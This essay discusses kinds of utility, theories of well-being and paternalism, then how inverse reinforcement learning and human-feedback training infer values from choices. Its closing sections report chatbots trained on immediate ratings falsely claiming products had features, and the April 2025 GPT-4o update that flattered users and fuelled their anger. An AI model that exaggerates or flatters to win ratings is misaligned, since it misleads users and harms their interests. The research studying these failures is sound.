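Suppose that a woman has seen a fair coin land heads six times in a row and can bet on the next toss. If she bets on tails and is right, she wins $1 with probability 0.45. If she bets on heads and is right, she wins $1 with probability 0.55. She bets on tails. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that she likes money equally well however the coin lands. If she thinks that tails has probability t, betting on it makes sense only if

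0.45t > 0.55(1 − t),

so t must be above 0.55. Her belief is false, since the coin is fair. The only other explanation is that she prefers winning money on tails after a run of heads and on heads after a run of tails, which Kőszegi and Rabin consider too odd to take seriously.

Once the observer knows that she mistakenly expects a streak to end, he can learn more from her other choices. Suppose that after six heads she prefers to get blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, rather than the reverse, and that after six tails she has the opposite preference. In both cases she assigns blueberries to the side she thinks is more likely, so she prefers blueberries. If the observer assumed that she was always rational, he would have to conclude that her taste in fruit depended on the coin, and he would not learn which fruit she prefers.

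They apply the same method to people's beliefs about their own behaviour. People bet a small amount on whether they will later choose a full meal or an appetiser. If they bet on the meal when hungry and the appetiser when full, but their later choice depends only on how hungry they are when they choose, they have mispredicted their own behaviour. Loewenstein and colleagues described the same projection from the present state.

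The method works best for beliefs that researchers can check. In the cold-water experiment, they could ask students to bet on which trial had the higher total on their own discomfort meters. A student who bet on the short trial would reveal a false belief. If a student bet correctly and still chose the long trial, his choice would be harder to interpret, because he might value something besides comfort or might not have used what he knew.

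Even a person who never makes mistakes may have feelings that no choice reveals. In *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin consider someone who dislikes having less money than another person but dislikes hurting others even more. She will never take the other person's money, so her choices won't show that she minds having less. Asking whether she would like somebody else to take it doesn't help, because she would still cause the harm by agreeing. Economists normally avoid this problem by assuming that an outcome is equally good for a person whatever else she could have chosen. Kőszegi and Rabin think this assumption is usually reasonable, but when it isn't, they recommend measuring happiness directly in each situation.

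### Keeping only the choices that agree

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious approach, which does not require a theory of why people make mistakes. An observer collects a person's choices under many conditions, such as different wordings, times or ways of presenting the options. Roughly, the observer counts one option as better than another only if the person never picks the second when both are available. If the choices conflict, the observer draws no conclusion about which option is better.

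In the cold-water case, this rule does not rank the two trials for a student who prefers the long one from memory and the short one from a description. That is less informative than the choice models above, but it avoids wrongly concluding that he likes pain. To rank the trials, the observer has to exclude one of the two choices, which Bernheim and Rangel allow if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Excluding the choice from memory would leave only a preference for the short trial. But the reason for excluding it comes from research on memory, not from the choices themselves.

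The rule also can't detect a mistake that people make under every condition on record. The amnesic picks the faulty toaster about half the time, so his choices never favour either one. If the observer also records what he does when the faulty toaster has a warning label, and excludes the choices he makes without it, his choices favour the normal one. Each new condition may expose a mistake, but it may also create a conflict that removes a comparison the observer could otherwise have made.

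### Data that narrow the possibilities

Real-time reports are most useful for showing whether a value is positive or negative. On the discomfort meter, where zero meant no pain, the average student's reading stayed above 5 throughout the extra 30 seconds, so it is hard to believe that the extra time was worth +0.79 as an experience. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because moving a dial is itself behaviour, and somebody could in theory report pain whenever he felt pleasure. To rule this out, the observer has to assume that people who report pain are usually in pain. That is far safer than assuming that people choose whatever hurts least, but it doesn't show whether the student cared about anything besides how he felt.

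Comparing described options with remembered ones shows whether a preference survives full information. The two immersions are the same in both cases, so if one person reverses his preference, the reason must be how he thought about them. But someone still has to decide which choice to trust. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) left that decision to the participants. With money at stake, participants said which principles of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then chose between lotteries. When a choice broke one of their principles, they could reconsider, and many revised the choice to fit the principle. This is good evidence that they regarded the original choice as a mistake, though some may have revised it just to look consistent.

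Choices made in different states can measure the size of an error. We can convert the percentages of Read and van Leeuwen's office workers who picked an unhealthy snack into values with the exponential rule:

| State when choosing | Expecting to be hungry | Expecting to be sated |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | ln(78/22) = 1.27 | ln(42/58) = −0.32 |
| Sated | ln(56/44) = 0.24 | ln(26/74) = −1.05 |

Suppose that workers whose present and future states matched chose correctly. An unhealthy snack is then worth 1.27 more than a healthy one to a hungry worker and 1.05 less to a sated one. Under the projection formula, a hungry worker choosing for a time when he will be full would value the unhealthy snack, relative to the healthy one, at (1 − a) × (−1.05) + a × 1.27, which equals −0.32 when a is about 0.31. The same calculation for sated workers who expected to be hungry gives an a of about 0.44. The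 two estimates are fairly close for such a simple formula. Together, the four groups' choices show both what the workers wanted and how far they misjudged it.

The result depends on assuming that people choose correctly when they are as hungry at the time of choosing as they will be when they eat. Someone trying to eat better might say that hunger distorts his judgement even when he will be hungry later, and that he chooses best after lunch. He would then really prefer the apple, and the value of 1.27 would measure temptation.

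Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can distinguish between values when the choice alone cannot. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob has been betting very confidently, which suggests that he might hold the one hand that beats hers. She calls his bet, which is consistent with two aims that are exact opposites in this situation. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to please Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win.

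If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when those chances are high or when they are low, but only if we knew what its variables stood for. With a human Alice, we would have to work out which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob's confidence. In practice it would be easier to watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, though inferring her aims from that would again depend on assumptions about how people pursue what they want.

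## Which utility should count as a person's good

Choices alone don't show how much each immersion hurt a student in the cold-water experiment from second to second, how the student remembers the two trials, or why he chose to repeat the longer one. An observer who knew all this would know that the longer trial contained more pain and that the student wanted it anyway. The observer would still have to decide what makes an outcome good for someone before saying which trial was better for the student.

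Experiments can show that the kinds of utility differ, but not which of them matters. Kahneman and colleagues therefore limit their 1997 analysis to situations in which "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion". They think these situations certainly include some human outcomes, but not all. A choice between two versions of a medical procedure that give the same diagnosis is a good candidate, while the choice of whether to have children is a much less obvious one.

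Calling experienced utility "a relevant criterion" leaves room for other criteria. Someone can agree that the student made a mistake about his own comfort while denying that comfort is all there is to a good life. Better measurement would not settle whether it is. Edgeworth's hedonimeter could measure exactly how much a person suffers for her work, but that would give us no new reason to think that only her suffering counts.

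The main candidates for what counts as a person's good are how her experiences feel, whether she gets what she prefers, and how she judges her own life. Some philosophers add that things such as friendship and knowledge are good for people whatever they feel or want, but no kind of utility measures those directly.

### How experiences feel

In the late 1970s Kahneman invented a puzzle about a patient who needs a painful injection every day and never gets used to it. Kahneman thought it obvious that people would pay more to reduce the number of injections from 10 to 5 than from 20 to 15, although both reductions would spare them five equally painful injections.

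One could defend the patient by saying that he cares about proportions. But suppose a clinic has enough new pills to replace five injections, and two equally rich patients need them, one facing 20 injections and the other 10. If the clinic went by willingness to pay, it would give the pills to the patient facing 10. The other patient could fairly complain that the pills would have spared him just as much pain.

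Kahneman turned this complaint into a general standard, objective happiness, which is the average of a person's instant utility over a period. The ratings are subjective, but anyone who has them can calculate the average, and the person's later opinion of the period can't change it. He later explored whether governments could appraise public projects by measuring experience instead of asking people what they would pay. People who say what they would pay for a quieter street have to predict how much they will enjoy the quiet, and they tend to exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about and forget that they will get used to it. Measuring how residents of quiet and noisy streets feel doesn't depend on such predictions.

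Treating experienced utility as a person's good also gives a simple account of why pain is bad. If a woman burns her hand, the burn seems bad for her because it hurts, not because it will make her rate her life lower or because it frustrates a preference.

In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, Hausman (2010) criticises economists who want to make happiness their goal instead of the satisfaction of preferences. One of his objections is that "happiness" is ambiguous. This matters because income is more closely related to how satisfied people are with their lives than to how much they enjoy their days. A government that set out to make people happy would therefore give more weight to income if it meant life satisfaction. He also rejects objective happiness as an account of welfare, even though its meaning is clear.

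Apart from the disputes about adding up moments, the best-known objection to the standard is a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagines a machine that can give you any experiences you like, and while you are in it you believe they are real. If only experience matters, you should plug in for life. Many people would refuse, because they want to have friends and write novels, not just feel as though they do.

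Defenders of experienced utility can reply that people refuse because they distrust the machine or dislike drastic change, and these motives probably explain some refusals. But even if the objection succeeds, it refutes only the claim that nothing except experience matters. It gives no reason to doubt that a less painful examination is better for a patient than a more painful one with the same result.

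### Getting what one prefers

Most economists who judge whether someone is better off ask whether she has more of what she prefers. This standard has an advantage over the first one because it can include anything a person cares about. If a medical student ranks a hospital highly because her husband can find work nearby, the standard gives his career the same weight she does. It also counts the wish of someone who would rather not enter Nozick's machine. Nobody else has to decide how much prestige, company or sleep should matter to the student.

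However, if welfare is simply getting what one prefers, some odd preferences count too. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a seriously ill stranger on a train. You hope he recovers, and you never hear of him again. If he later dies, your life has gone worse on this view because something you wanted did not happen, even though his death does not affect anything you do or feel.

Parfit also imagined a drug whose effects are neither pleasant nor painful. Anyone who takes it wakes each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and this desire would become very painful if it went unmet for an hour. The supply is unlimited, so an addict satisfies the desire every day for the rest of his life. If we judge a life by adding up its satisfied desires, weighted by strength, the addiction has made his life much better, which is hard to believe.

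Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson got around these cases by arguing that a person's preferences are good but fallible evidence of welfare, even if welfare does not consist in satisfying them. Preferences can mislead in some cases and still be the best evidence available. In 2010 Hausman therefore recommended that economists keep measuring welfare by preference satisfaction, while allowing that information about happiness is sometimes useful.

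The philosopher Sarch replies that this defence is incomplete until someone shows that people's self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least more reliable than other evidence. Research on memory and forecasting suggests that their reliability varies. A diner ordering her usual dish can judge well what she will enjoy, but the cold-water students judged poorly which trial had hurt more.

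An economist who says that preferences are evidence of welfare, but does not say what welfare is, has no direct way to find out how good the evidence is. He can still look for preferences that disappear when people learn more about the options, and treat those as unreliable. Bernheim and Rangel's rule similarly sets aside comparisons on which a person's choices conflict. These tests can expose bad evidence, but they can't show that the remaining preferences are good evidence.

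### A person's own verdict on her life

Surveys often ask people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some social scientists treat the answer as more than a useful measure and think that well-being consists in a person's favourable judgement of her life. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, the philosopher Michael Plant traces the appeal of this view to what he calls subjectivism, the idea that each of us decides what makes our own life go well.

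Plant's example is a painter who is poor and miserable, and whose work nobody accepts, but who judges that his life goes better than it would if he became an accountant. It would be strange to insist that accountancy would be better for him when he emphatically disagrees. Plant also describes someone who greatly enjoyed a hard-partying youth and was very satisfied with it at the time, but who in old age concludes that life was going badly then. Subjectivism allows people to revise their verdicts in this way, but the two verdicts are about the same years, so a subjectivist has to say which one counts.

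Plant argues that this view is the same as a theory Parfit considered, on which only desires about one's life as a whole count. That theory explains why the drug in Parfit's example does the addict no good. He wants each injection, but hardly anyone wants a life of wanting injections.

The philosopher Daniel Haybron objects that people have no settled way of weighing a marriage against a career, so their overall judgements of their lives must be partly arbitrary. Plant replies that if people really are the authorities on their own lives, they may weigh things however they please. This answers the objection to the theory, but arbitrary judgements are still a problem for surveys. If a woman would say 6 today and 8 tomorrow though nothing in her life had changed, we learn little from her answer.

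Plant's main objection to subjectivism is that it makes a good life too easy to have. If judging that your life is going perfectly makes it so, anyone can have a perfect life by deciding to judge it that way. The philosopher Wayne Sumner requires that the judgement be informed and truly the person's own. Plant thinks this does not help, because someone could know that two is a prime number and choose that as the reason their life is perfect.

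Subjectivists can reply that people do not make judgements at will. A man who announces that his life is perfect in order to raise his well-being does not thereby believe it, just as he cannot decide to believe that it is raining. This seems right in such cases, but it does not help with sincere judgements that come from low expectations. A woman brought up to expect nothing may honestly rate a life of drudgery at 9, and a subjectivist would have to agree with her. As Plant points out, a government could then raise well-being by persuading people to be content with what they have, which might be cheaper than improving their circumstances.

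His other objection concerns animals. A dog presumably cannot judge its life as a whole, so if well-being consists in such judgements, burning the dog does not make anything worse for it. One could reply that well-being is pleasure for dogs and satisfaction for humans. Plant answers that there would then have been a first ape among our ancestors whose good consisted in satisfaction, although its nearly identical parents' good consisted in pleasure. This answer is not very strong, since the ability to judge one's life could have developed, and come to matter, gradually. He asks more persuasively why pleasure should be good only for creatures that can't evaluate their lives. If a burn is bad for a dog because of how it feels, it is hard to see why the same would not be true for an animal that can also judge its life.

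Plant does not oppose satisfaction surveys. The satisfaction question takes thirty seconds or less, while the day reconstruction method takes about forty minutes. People may also have a right to have governments consult their own standards, even when those standards are mistaken.

### The painter, the amnesic and the addict

In popular legend, Vincent van Gogh was poor, lonely and ill, sold almost nothing, and went on painting until he killed himself. Suppose the legend is accurate, and that he would have had a much pleasanter life if he had stayed in his first job, as an art dealer. By the standard of total experienced utility, he should have remained a dealer. If he preferred to paint and thought his life was better for it, the other two standards favour painting.

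Many people side with the painter, but his fame makes it hard to know why. His pictures have given other people enormous pleasure, which is a reason to be glad that he painted them but does not show that painting them was good for him. To set that pleasure aside, we can imagine that a fire destroyed all the pictures on the day he died. People who still think that he chose well believe that a person's own aims matter to their good beyond any pleasure they bring. Those who now hesitate were probably influenced by the pleasure the pictures gave others.

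The legend may also exaggerate his misery. It consists mostly of his worst episodes and his death, and people tend to judge someone else's experience by its worst moment and its end. A record of his days might have included thousands of absorbed hours at the easel. Kahneman's standard depends on what such a record would have contained, not on the legend.

The amnesic with the two toasters is a problem for preferences and for verdicts. He is indifferent between the toasters, and his opinion of his life probably doesn't reflect shocks he has forgotten. Both standards therefore imply that it makes no difference to him which toaster he uses, unless we ask what he would prefer or think if he knew about the shock. With that correction, they agree with experienced utility. But the correction seems to work because he would object to the pain, and the pain is the same whether or not anyone tells him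 about it.

The third case is an addict who does not regret the addiction. Suppose the drug gives him one hour a day at +8, followed by ten hours at −2, and that otherwise he would feel neutral. The drug then lowers his daily total by 12 points, but he thinks of the wonderful hour and says the drug is worth it. If he is neglecting duration, as Kahneman and colleagues suspect of such addicts, his approval is a mistake by his own standards, and showing him the record of his feelings might change his mind.

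If he looks at the record and still approves, the standards really conflict. Sumner would ask whether the approval is his own or an effect of the drug. That is a sensible question, but an observer who asks it only about people whose tastes he disapproves of is assuming the answer.

| Standard | Miserable painter | Amnesic | Addict without regrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total experienced utility | Better off as a dealer | Better off with the normal toaster | Worse off with the drug |
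| Preferences as they are | Better off painting | No difference | Better off with the drug |
| Preferences with full information | Better off painting, if he would still choose it | Better off with the normal toaster | Depends on whether the record changes his mind |
| His own verdict on his life | Better off painting | No difference, unless he learns of the shocks | Better off with the drug, while he approves of it |

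Fully informed preferences give believable answers in all three cases, but this standard doesn't work for a dog, which can't be fully informed. It also requires an observer to guess what a person would want if he knew more. The guess is easy for the amnesic and very hard for the painter, who could not have imagined forty contented years in a shop as vividly as the life he had.

### Kahneman's change of mind

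By the time he wrote with Riis, Kahneman no longer thought that only experience mattered, and he later moved further from his original view. In *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise*, a December 2018 episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him why people don't spend more time with their friends, given how much they enjoy it. Kahneman answered that people don't maximise happiness in that sense but "actually want to maximize their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives", and he gave this as one of his reasons for leaving the field.

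He had made a similar argument that October in an interview with the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*. According to Quartz's *A Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don’t really want to be happy*, he said satisfaction comes mostly from comparisons. In his view, people ask whether they have achieved what they and others expected of them, and this can take them away from friends whose company they enjoy.

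In 2022 Kahneman qualified a *Haaretz* headline that said he had given up on happiness. He had given up on it as the solution, he said, but had not adopted life satisfaction in its place. His theory of well-being did not match what people wanted for themselves, he could not see how to fix it, and he moved on to other work. He also doubted that people could pursue experience over a lifetime even if they wanted to, since they keep only their memories.

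The behavioural scientist Paul Dolan disagreed with Kahneman on two points. First, he thought it was not obvious what people want, since among a few hundred students at the London School of Economics, 60 per cent said they would choose life satisfaction over day-to-day happiness and 40 per cent said the opposite. Second, he argued that people's goals are a poor measure of their good, because much research, including Kahneman's, has found that people misjudge what will make them feel good.

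Dolan's second point works well against goals people adopt because they expect to enjoy the result. A man who works for a promotion because he thinks it will cheer him up every morning can be mistaken. The point is weaker against someone who wants the promotion for its own sake and expects it to make her mornings slightly worse, because research on forecasting errors can't show that she is wrong to want it. The medical students' rankings suggest that such people are common, since prestige influenced their choices much more than it influenced their forecasts of happiness.

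Kahneman's argument also needs a premise that he did not supply, that getting what one wants is good for a person. Without it, the fact that people want satisfying lives does not show that satisfaction is good for them. Economists make the same value judgement when they use preferences as the standard. Kahneman had good reason to be troubled by a theory of well-being that most people would not choose to live by, but the mismatch alone does not show whether the theory or the people should change.

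### Mistakes and paternalism

Consumer sovereignty is the principle that people's own choices should determine what counts as good for them and, within limits, what they get. Economists often defend it by arguing that people generally know what is good for them. Kahneman and colleagues reply that this claim is less secure than economists assume, because ordinary people exposed themselves to pain they could have avoided. They ask whether preferences formed with almost no regard for duration "deserve respect".

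Respecting a preference can mean treating it as a good guide to the person's welfare, or it can mean not interfering with it. The cold-water experiment is relevant only to the first meaning. A friend may think you are making a mistake and still think you have the right to make it.

Kahneman and colleagues reject "one of the arguments commonly raised against" paternalism, but they do not offer this as a case for it. They think the value of freedom and the high risk that those with coercive power will abuse it are sounder reasons for leaving people alone, and neither reason requires people to be rational. They write that an economist who assumes that people never make such mistakes "merely denies the existence of a real dilemma".

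Their own evidence gives another reason for caution. Interference is justified only if the official judges better than the person he overrules. The doctors who rated colonoscopies gave as little weight to duration as their patients did, and healthy people underestimate how good life on dialysis is. An official who banned something because he imagined it would make people miserable could easily make the same errors on a larger scale.

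A policy of telling people how to spend their money might start with an argument like the economist Tibor Scitovsky's. In 1976 he argued that American consumers spent too much on comforts and too little on pleasures, and that people in other cultures were better at pursuing happiness. He may have been right, but he had no measurements of experienced utility and relied on his readers' intuitions, which are a poor basis for such a policy.

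Some remedies do not require coercion. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "libertarian paternalism" for policies that steer people towards better choices while leaving all options open, such as enrolling employees in a pension scheme that they are free to leave. Giving people information is an even milder remedy. Almost everyone who reads a description of the two immersions picks the shorter one, so a researcher who wanted to spare the students pain could have shown them the description and let them choose.

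The amnesic needs more than a description, because he would forget it. A permanent warning label would protect him without taking anything away. Removing the faulty toaster would also be easy to defend, since he has no attachment to it and would presumably agree if he understood. Taking away the painter's brushes would be much more serious, even if it made him feel better, because he would understand what he was losing and would object.

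## Machines that learn what people value from what they choose

An official who wants to steer people towards what is good for them has to work out what that is. So does a company whose software selects people's news, recommends products or answers questions. The company can't ask every user about every item, so it trains the software largely on what users do, such as clicking on a post or approving an answer.

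Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, is the search for a reward function that explains somebody's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a high reward.

### From choices to a reward function

Suppose a woman eats out on three evenings, twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. An observer wants to know which she prefers. For simplicity, he considers only two candidate reward functions. In one, the café is worth 1 more to her than the doughnut shop, and in the other it is worth 1 less. He has no reason to favour either, so he gives each a probability of one half.

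He then needs a choice model, usually the exponential rule that converted 22 choices out of 32 into a value of +0.79 for extra time in cold water. If the options differ in value by 1, she picks the better one with probability e/(1 + e), about 0.73.

Next he calculates how likely her three choices are under each candidate. If she prefers doughnuts, the probability is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.144. If she prefers the café, it is 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73, or 0.053. The two candidates started out equally probable, so the probability that she prefers doughnuts is now 0.144/(0.144 + 0.053), or 0.73. Another evening of doughnuts would raise it to 0.88. In large problems, many programs skip the probabilities and report only the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely.

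Most behaviour involves a series of choices, such as which streets a person takes on the way to dinner. An observer gives each situation along the way its own reward and assumes that the person chooses based on the sum of the rewards she expects from there on. Most of the kinds of utility correspond to some part of this calculation.

| Part of the calculation | What it resembles | Where the resemblance fails |
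|---|---|---|
| The reward in one situation | Instant utility | It includes anything that affects her choices, whether or not she feels it |
| The sum of rewards along a path | Total utility | Later rewards usually count for less |
| The sum she expects, given her beliefs | Predicted utility | The observer has to assume what she believes |
| The expected sum, multiplied by a number that sets how consistently she chooses | Decision utility | It fails only if her preferences are unstable |

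Remembered utility has no place here unless the observer builds it into the choice model, for example by assuming that she compares peak-end averages.

The first row causes the most confusion, because "reward" sounds like a feeling. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning recovers people's preferences, but not the more basic evaluations of experience that help produce them. In his example, a machine that sees Miriam get a flu jab might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she only wants to avoid the flu.

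Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam and the jab lowers her chance of catching it from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. The jab is worth 0.06 × 100 = 6 to her. A machine that records this as a reward for being vaccinated will predict her choice correctly, but it will also recommend the jab in a year when the vaccine doesn't work and is worth nothing to her. De Font-Reaulx therefore wants machines to infer some of a person's values from her other values, as well as from her actions. This would also help with outcomes she has never had to choose about, such as finding a scorpion in the bedroom.

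His proposal should make predictions more reliable in new situations, but Miriam might want to avoid the flu because of the fever or because she would lose a week of work. Her decision about the jab is the same in both cases, so a machine would need other evidence to tell whether the reason it had found was a feeling or another means to an end.

### Allowing for mistakes

The exponential rule treats mistakes as random. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, objected that many mistakes are systematic. Someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit, and a model that predicts his smoking accurately can still be wrong about what he values.

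The choice model includes two kinds of mistake, false beliefs and a form of impatience in which a person divides the value of a reward by 1 plus the delay in days. She would then take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her today. But she would also plan to take $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, because today they are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to her. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

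In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. An observer who knew nothing about temptation might conclude that Alice prefers doughnuts and Beth likes walking.

The same idea changes the calculation for the woman with three dinners. Suppose she walked past the doughnut shop's door on the two evenings she ate there, but not on the evening she ate at the café. The observer now considers a second choice model, in which standing at the door adds 2 to the pull of the doughnuts and nothing to their value. He starts by giving all four combinations the same probability.

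| What she prefers | Choice model | Probability of her three choices | Probability of the combination afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café | No temptation | 0.053 | 0.06 |
| Doughnuts | No temptation | 0.144 | 0.17 |
| Café | Temptation at the door | 0.391 | 0.47 |
| Doughnuts | Temptation at the door | 0.244 | 0.29 |

The probability that she prefers the café rises from 0.27 to 0.53, although her choices are the same. Similarly, Evans and colleagues' fuller model gave a probability of 0.59 that a person preferred the café after two visits to a doughnut shop and one to the café.

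They also showed Alice's and Beth's routes to 120 people who had already seen evidence that both preferred the café. The participants rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best for Beth's. This is good evidence that the program's inferences about such cases are much like people's. It can't show that the program or the participants are right, because Alice and Beth are invented and have no preferences to check.

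Allowing for mistakes also gives a choice more possible explanations. If Beth's longer route leads towards a closed noodle shop as well, she may have wanted noodles and not known that it had closed. The observer decided that the pull at the door was temptation when he wrote that it adds nothing to the doughnuts' value. An observer who thought that Beth enjoys doughnuts more when she can smell them would have added the 2 to their value.

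### When the choice model is slightly wrong

Nobody has a perfect model of how people choose, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the values a program infers. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. Both concern programs that pick the reward function with the highest likelihood, and they set aside the problem that several reward functions may fit the same behaviour.

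Hong and colleagues prove a discouraging result for actions that vary continuously, as in steering a car. For any record of behaviour and any choice model, there could be a person whose choice probabilities are as close as we like to the model's in every situation, but whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one. The proof constructs a hypothetical person who departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions. The researchers think real people are unlikely to behave this way.

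The encouraging result assumes that, as the candidate reward varies, the likelihood of any action rises to a single peak and falls away from it at some minimum rate, which they call c. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the choice model,

where the error in the choice model measures how far its probabilities differ from the person's in the situations she actually meets. Roughly, the assumption holds if making chocolate more rewarding never leads someone to switch from chocolate to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks it. But in their tests on small simulated worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, which included data from human players, small errors in the model led to only small errors in the reward.

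This guarantee is reassuring only for a model that is already nearly right. In the cold-water example, suppose that students compare peak-end averages and that pain is as bad as the earlier calculation implied. A model in which they add up the moments would then predict that about 11 per cent choose the longer immersion, but 69 per cent did. With an error that large, the guarantee doesn't rule out the simpler model's result that the extra pain was good.

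### Clicks, ratings and comparisons

Companies train chatbots with a related method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its standard form, people read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A program called a reward model learns to score answers so that the differences between scores match people's picks, usually by the exponential rule. Companies then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

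What the score measures depends on what people were doing when they gave the feedback.

| Feedback | Closest kind of utility | Where the match is inexact |
|---|---|---|
| A click, or time spent on a post | Decision utility in a passing state | People click on a headline before reading the article, so a click also contains a forecast. They may linger on a post because it upsets them |
| A rating just after a conversation | Remembered utility of the conversation | If the user hasn't yet acted on the advice, the rating is partly a forecast of how it will turn out |
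| A comparison of two answers that nobody has used | Predicted utility | Reading an answer is itself an experience, and a paid rater may be judging on behalf of other people |
| A rating once the result is known | Remembered utility of a longer outcome | The user may not know how a different answer would have turned out |

None of these measures instant utility, which would require something like experience sampling.

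### Posts that people read and posts that they want

Social media companies have mostly relied on the first kind of feedback. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them in any of ten ways, such as replying, reposting or lingering for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted.

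In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Participants saw all the posts in random order and reported how happy, angry, sad and anxious each one made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

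The table shows how the ranked posts compared with the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger that the writer expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see posts like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. For political posts, the ranking therefore increased the behaviour that Twitter measured but showed people less of what they said they wanted. But over all posts, people slightly preferred the ranked ones, so users would not generally reject the ranking if they thought about it.

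The evidence about feelings is more mixed. The ranked posts made readers feel angrier, sadder and more anxious than the recent posts did, but also happier (by 0.12 standard deviations). The researchers had expected less of the three bad feelings and more happiness. These figures don't show whether the ranked feed was worse to read unless we can weigh an amusing post against an infuriating one. A user might also want to see posts that make her angry, because she thinks she ought to know what is going on.

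Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's twenty or so posts by that person's stated wishes and kept the top ten. The new feed contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's and made readers happier, but almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, the hostility fell a good deal and readers did not see more of their own side. This tie-break relies on a judgement that hostility is bad, which did not come from the users' answers.

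These results come from a small pool of posts, half of which Twitter's ranking had already selected. A platform that ranked millions of posts by what users say they want might find polite posts from the other political side that they would welcome.

### Ratings before and after the result

A user may rate a chatbot's advice before she knows whether it was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, use "foresight value" for the utility she expects from the advice at that point, given her beliefs about the future. Because the chatbot's answer can change those beliefs, training on immediate ratings rewards answers that raise her hopes, whether or not those hopes are justified.

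They tested this with a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with some feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. She can learn about the three products on offer only by asking the chatbot, which has the full list of features. The customer's true utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys something without the feature. If she buys a product that has it, her utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. Someone who pays $800 when a suitable television was available for $600 has a utility of 0.75.

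The researchers trained small language models as chatbots, using ratings from a larger one that played the customer. When the customer rated the chatbot before finding out what she had bought, her satisfaction rose during training while her true utility fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way told customers that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. In the alternative method, a language model first simulated the purchase and its result, and the customer then rated the chatbot. The simulated result did not depend on how the chatbot had described the product, so exaggeration no longer earned a higher rating. True utility rose during training, and the chatbots became more truthful.

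Liang and colleagues also tested the finished chatbots on 200 people, who shopped for products with features that the researchers specified. Each participant rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product had the specified features, and all participants rated the service again.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the result |
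|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row alone is not enough to tell the good chatbot from the bad one. Their immediate ratings were almost identical, although the bad one's customers usually came to regret the purchase.

The participants didn't own or use anything they bought, so the second rating measures whether they got what they had asked for, not how much they enjoyed a television. That is closer to satisfying a preference. The result is strong evidence that a rating can be an inaccurate forecast when the chatbot controls the information the forecast depends on.

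### Flattery

Something similar seems to have happened on a much larger scale in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update, released on 25 April, to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

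OpenAI said in an earlier post, quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the update gave weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which weakened the influence of the other reward models. Some testers thought the new version was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it after users responded well in trials comparing it with the old one.

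Users give a thumbs-up to a single answer within seconds, so the rating is unlikely to reflect what the answer leads to. The testers who felt uneasy had more experience with the chatbot, but their unease was harder to express as a number. This is the company's explanation of its own mistake, and outsiders can't check how much each signal contributed. But controlled experiments have since confirmed that people give higher ratings to answers that take their side.

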